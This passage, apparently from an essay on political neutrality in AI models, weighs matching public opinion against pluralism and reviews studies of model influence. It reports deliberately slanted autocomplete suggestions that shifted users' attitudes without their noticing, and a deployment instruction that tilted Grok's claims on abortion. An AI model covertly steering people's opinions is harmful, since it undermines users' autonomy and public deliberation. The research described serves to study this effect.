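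In the election study, many of the models refused to predict who would win, but they did estimate how voters as a whole, and each candidate's supporters, would respond to exit polls. Cen and colleagues could work out an implied prediction from these estimates. For GPT-4o, the prediction varied with the subject of the poll question. Its answers on education, immigration and climate change implied an electorate closer to Kamala Harris's voters, while its answers on how well the federal government was working implied one closer to Donald Trump's. A developer may have good reasons to stop a model from forecasting an election, such as preventing misinformation, but a safeguard that blocks only direct questions serves those reasons poorly.

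## Should a model's answers follow public opinion?

Developers have to decide what a model should write when somebody asks about abortion or taxes. One proposal is to match public opinion, either by reflecting the spread of views or by giving the majority's view. Finding that a model's answers differ from public opinion doesn't show that they should match, because the public could be mistaken or the developer could have a good reason to aim for something else.

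### Reasons to follow the public

The democratic argument for following public opinion is that nobody elected the companies that train models. When citizens disagree about values, a democracy gives each of them an equal say, so it seems wrong for a few developers to have more influence than everyone else over what millions of voters read.

Tsirtsis and colleagues found an example of that influence on the social network X, where users can click a button for Grok to explain a post. They ran X's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each. Grok's claims supported pro-choice posts 35 per cent of the time and pro-life posts more than half of the time. They then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. The difference was no longer statistically significant without the guideline that asked for "truthful and based insights" and for challenges to mainstream narratives.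 The sample is small and a language model labelled the claims, but the experiment shows how one line of instructions can tilt what people read about abortion.

Matching the public would only partly remove this power, since the company would still choose the poll, the population and the wording of the questions. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, add that a model trained on "aggregate preference" actually follows the preferences of whichever raters the developer could afford to hire.

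A third argument is that people will trust a model more if its answers reflect their views. But on an issue that splits the public 70 to 30, a model that always agrees with the majority gives the other 30 per cent a good reason to distrust it. The rating studies suggest that neutral answers would build more trust, because Republicans became more interested in using models that had been told to be neutral.

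Letting the public help write a model's rules would also respect the democratic argument without making the model repeat polls. Most people might even favor a rule that chatbots shouldn't take the majority's side. *Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* argues that a written constitution is easier for the public to debate than the opaque choices of paid raters. It points to Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in which Anthropic used public input to write a model's principles, and reports that the resulting model performed at least as well as the original.

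### Reasons not to

Majorities can be badly wrong. In 1958, 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people and 94 per cent disapproved, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*. A model that followed the majority would have argued against such marriages every time, and one that matched the whole distribution of opinion would have done so in about 94 answers out of 100. Gallup did not find majority approval until 1997, so the majority-following model would have argued against these marriages for almost four decades.

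Kazeev and Phan make the same case with current surveys. For example, about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think that a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and in some countries most adults do. They argue that democratic approval can make a norm legitimate without making it good. They want developers to train models for competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law, and to adapt them to local opinion only within those limits.

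This floor probably wouldn't have helped in 1958, when many American states banned interracial marriage. A model could have described the bans accurately and honestly, and courts could have applied them predictably. Ruling out an argument for the bans requires a commitment to equality, which isn't on the list. Supporters of public opinion could add that commitment too, since most democracies limit majorities by protecting basic rights. But then polls would matter only in easier cases, because rights would decide the hardest ones.

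Opinion also changes, and not always in the same direction. American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65 per cent in May 2026, according to Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth*. Fortune (2026) describes the views of Democrats and independents as largely stable, so the decline came mainly from Republicans. A model matched to the 2023 figure would now be six points off. A developer can't solve this by guessing where opinion is heading, because the direction can differ between countries. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of people who consider divorce morally wrong fell from 59 to 30 per cent in Kenya and rose from 53 to 65 per cent in India.

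A model that reflects the public as a whole can leave out minority views. *Justice After Identity (2026)* points out that a single moderate answer can hide clusters of people with incompatible views. If half of a country strongly supports a policy and half strongly opposes it, the average position is neutral, though nobody holds it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale (2026)* cites research in which language models' summaries systematically underrepresented minority perspectives and changed with the order of the contributions.

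Finally, surveys record what people believe is right, which doesn't establish that it is. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, invoke David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. Someone unsure about the death penalty may be curious to know that most people support it, but would still need to hear why. Widespread agreement can count as evidence when people have reached their views independently, which is less likely if they have all consulted the same few chatbots.

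### Which public?

A model with users everywhere has no single public to follow. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries (Pew Research Center, 2026), 73 per cent of people in Brazil called abortion morally unacceptable, compared with 15 per cent in Germany. Most of the other respondents considered it acceptable or not a moral issue.

Suppose that a developer wanted one answer for both countries. Giving each country equal weight, 44 per cent of the combined public finds abortion unacceptable, which is a minority. But Brazil has about two and a half times as many people as Germany, and giving each person equal weight produces

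$$\frac{2.5 \times 73 + 1 \times 15}{3.5} \approx 56 \text{ per cent},$$

which is a majority. The developer's choice of weights would decide which side the model took, and no poll can say which weights are right.

Giving each country its own answer would avoid the calculation, but a Brazilian who lives in Berlin could reasonably belong to either public. People within a country also disagree. In Israel, 89 per cent of secular Jews think abortion should be legal in all or most cases, compared with 12 per cent of Orthodox and ultra-Orthodox Jews, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for legal abortion is widespread in many places, especially in Europe*.

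Measured public opinion depends as much on the question asked as on the population surveyed. In India, 67 per cent of adults called abortion morally unacceptable in 2025, but in 2023, 59 per cent thought that it should be legal in all or most cases. Both can be true, because many people don't want the law to ban everything they disapprove of. A model would sound opposed to abortion if it were matched to the first result, but supportive of abortion rights if it were matched to the second.

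If developers don't decide which public a model should reflect, its training data will in effect determine that. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues had an early version of GPT-3 summarise a text on Australia's firearms policy, and the summary recast the policy as a threat to liberty. That model is long out of use, but the example shows how an American framing can replace the one in a user's document.

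### Why full neutrality may be impossible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues argue that a developer who tries to avoid these problems by favouring nobody can't fully succeed. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. Moderate views are political positions too, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They also argue that neutrality can't be verified, since nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be sure of a developer's intentions. The training data and the people who rate answers also introduce biases.

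Some of these points prove less than the title suggests. That neutrality depends on valuing tolerance doesn't mean that a two-sided answer on income tax favours higher or lower taxes. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a limited kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind it. They also think that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways to approximate it:

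| Technique | What happens | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users lose useful information, and refusing one side more often is itself a bias |
| Avoidance | The model says something related without answering | It can confuse users, and the fact it picks can hint at a position |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must define "reasonable", and answers become long |
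| Output transparency | The model gives a biased answer and labels it | A labelled bias can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets consistent treatment | The shared answer can be slanted, and it ignores personal needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's leaning | It can reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's biases | The biases remain |
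| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users may be confused, and unsafe models may spread |

A model can't easily avoid appearing to take a stance, because people could read even a factual answer as an endorsement. For example, if a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, a model might reply that the current share is 30 per cent, and the user could think it endorses that figure.

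Fisher and colleagues suggest making systems more transparent with a "political nutrition label", which would show a model's leanings on several dimensions and where they likely come from. They leave open who would decide what goes on the label.

### When two sides are one too many

Reasonable pluralism, a term from Rawls, can be criticized as "both-sidesism" because presenting two sides can make a weak one look stronger than it is. Defenders usually reply that this is mainly a problem for questions of fact. Kazeev and Phan otherwise oppose following preferences, but they accept pluralism for trade-offs between values, such as individualism and collectivism, because no external benchmark makes either side clearly correct.

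Questions often involve disagreement about both facts and values. For example, people disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder, which is a factual question, and about whether a state may execute murderers even if doing so deters no one, which is a question of values. A good answer could follow the evidence on deterrence and still treat both moral views fairly. If the evidence for deterrence is poor, the case for the death penalty loses one of its arguments, but that is no reason to call the answer biased.

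The reply doesn't cover settled moral questions. Fisher and colleagues tested older models on 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and wanted direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead gave several perspectives 68.8 per cent of the time. Listing the pros and cons of a basic right creates a false balance about values.

Developers therefore need to sort questions before deciding how to answer them. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models judge the values in a text, sorts issues into two kinds. An issue is one of "consensus" if it has a broad basis in law, science or ethical convention, and one of "pluralism" if conclusions vary with people's beliefs. Answers on consensus issues must stay firm, and answers on pluralism issues must not leave out perspectives.

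But an issue can be a matter of consensus in one region and not in another, so public opinion becomes relevant again. Pew found that 96 per cent of Nigerians and 5 per cent of Germans consider homosexuality morally unacceptable. If consensus were defined purely by region, a model could give firm and opposite answers in the two countries.

### Models also change opinion

The argument so far has treated public opinion as independent of the models. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues tested whether a writing assistant can change it, in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026. Their two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

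In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed and could accept them with the tab key. GPT-3.5 wrote these suggestions and had been instructed to slant them in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then stated an opinion on a five-point scale.

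People who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote unaided. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so new information can't fully explain the result. An average difference of half a point could mean that half of the participants moved one point or that one in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other.

Even the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions showed a shift. This finding is less certain because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may already have differed from the others.

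The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4 made the suggestions, which leaned left or right depending on the topic. Participants' opinions again moved towards the model's side, while those of the control group did not. Telling participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, made no difference. This weakens the case for output transparency, which relies on people discounting a bias once they know about it.

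Most participants didn't notice the bias. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The researchers deliberately made the suggestions one-sided, so ordinary assistants may have smaller effects. They also measured opinions only in the short term, but other research suggests that effects can last. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study in which brief conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months.

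Small effects can also grow as people influence one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a social network in which an AI edits everybody's posts. Each person's opinion combines their original view, with weight *λ*, and the edited posts of people they follow. The AI moves each post part of the way towards a fixed position, keeping a share *m* of the original opinion. If everyone has the same *λ* and influence is evenly spread, the average opinion eventually shifts by the AI's initial bias multiplied by

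$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}.$$

With *λ* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, this is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60 per cent of whom used the AI, the shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the initial bias. The shift was smaller when people held on to their original views more firmly.

### Following an opinion that the model helped to form

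If models change public opinion and developers then match the models to the latest polls, those polls will partly reflect the models' own earlier influence. For example, suppose 50 per cent of people support a policy, and a chatbot gives supportive answers 60 per cent of the time. In each period, public support moves a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's figure.

If the developer leaves the chatbot alone, support rises to 51 per cent, then 51.9, and gradually approaches 60. Now suppose that the developer retunes it to every new poll, but that training always leaves it *b* points too supportive. If *s* is public support and *k* is the fraction by which people move,

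$$s_{t+1} = s_t + k\,\big((s_t + b) - s_t\big) = s_t + kb.$$

With *b* = 10 and *k* = 0.1, support rises by one point in every period. After 20 periods it is 70 per cent, past the point where the other chatbot's influence would have ended. Each comparison with the latest poll would show the same 10-point error, so the developer could think that nothing had changed. Other events and people would counteract this rise, but the example shows that frequent updating can strengthen the effect of a small lean.

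Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a related problem of double-counting. A model learns what its users believe and repeats it to them. They treat it as an independent source and become more confident, and the model learns from that confidence too. In their mathematical version, one model and *N* − 1 users are estimating an unknown quantity. The model gives each user's belief a weight of *λ*₁, and each user gives the model's a weight of *λ*₂. The group is certain to settle on a false value if

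$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for this to happen. Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so it isn't inevitable even with millions of users. The result also assumes that a correct answer exists, so it doesn't apply directly to questions of values. Double-counting can still make the majority on a moral question look larger and more certain than it otherwise would.

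Qiu and colleagues found some evidence of a feedback loop in a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of users' messages fell suddenly and lastingly after the release of new versions, though it rose in other cases. New versions may also attract different users or encourage different tasks, so a feedback loop may not have caused the drops.

Separating the two influences will get harder. *The social consequences of AI delegation (2026)* notes that models already shape some human behaviour before anybody records it as "human" data. A developer could use only polls from before chatbots became common, but those would miss every change of opinion since then, including changes people made for good reasons.

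### Comparing the options

A model that represents the public has the clearest target, but it faces every difficulty above, since it must follow a particular public at a particular time and takes part in the feedback loop. It may also be hard to build fairly. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs (2026)* describes models trained to reproduce the opinions of individual Swiss candidates, German parties and American voters. The training generally worked better than other methods, but accuracy varied significantly across the political spectrum, and the paper strongly cautions against using such models in practice until this is fixed. They seem better suited to forecasting polls than to advising voters.

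Several openly partisan models would resemble a country's newspapers. People wouldn't have to agree on what is reasonable, and no single company's view would dominate. Fisher and colleagues define this option by a minimum variance between the models' answers. That condition is too weak, because ten models could differ widely while all being on the left, or nine of the ten could have hardly any users. Labels can also mislead, as with Arya, the supposedly conservative model that often leaned left in the Washington Post's test. Even with varied models available, many people would probably choose one that agrees with them, because people in the PARETO ratings preferred texts that argued their own side's case.

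A model that adjusts to each user goes further in this direction and offers people the most control, but Tomašev and colleagues warn of "trust traps". In their simulations, each assistant keeps a record of its user's values and pulls the user back towards those recorded values. People use the assistant more when the record matches their current values, even if both have become badly suited to a changing society. An assistant that updates its record slowly can therefore keep people holding views they would otherwise have dropped. This result depends largely on the assumption that assistants pull users towards their past values, and how strongly real assistants do so is unknown. Faster updating reduces the problem in the simulations, but Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

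It matters whether the user or the chatbot chooses an answer's political slant. A user who asks for the best conservative case on immigration knows the answer will favor one side, but a user whose chatbot has inferred their politics from earlier conversations and adjusted its answer to match may think they are reading a neutral summary.

Presenting all reasonable views seems the best default of the four for contested issues. Developers don't have to keep retuning the model to match opinions that it has influenced, and users see arguments that they wouldn't have looked for. The model can still give one-sided answers to users who explicitly ask for them. The weak point is still the definition of "reasonable". Polls can help by showing which views have substantial support, and researchers can test whether the answers win maximum equal approval from people who disagree on the issue. A public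 process like the one behind Collective Constitutional AI could also give citizens a say in the definition.
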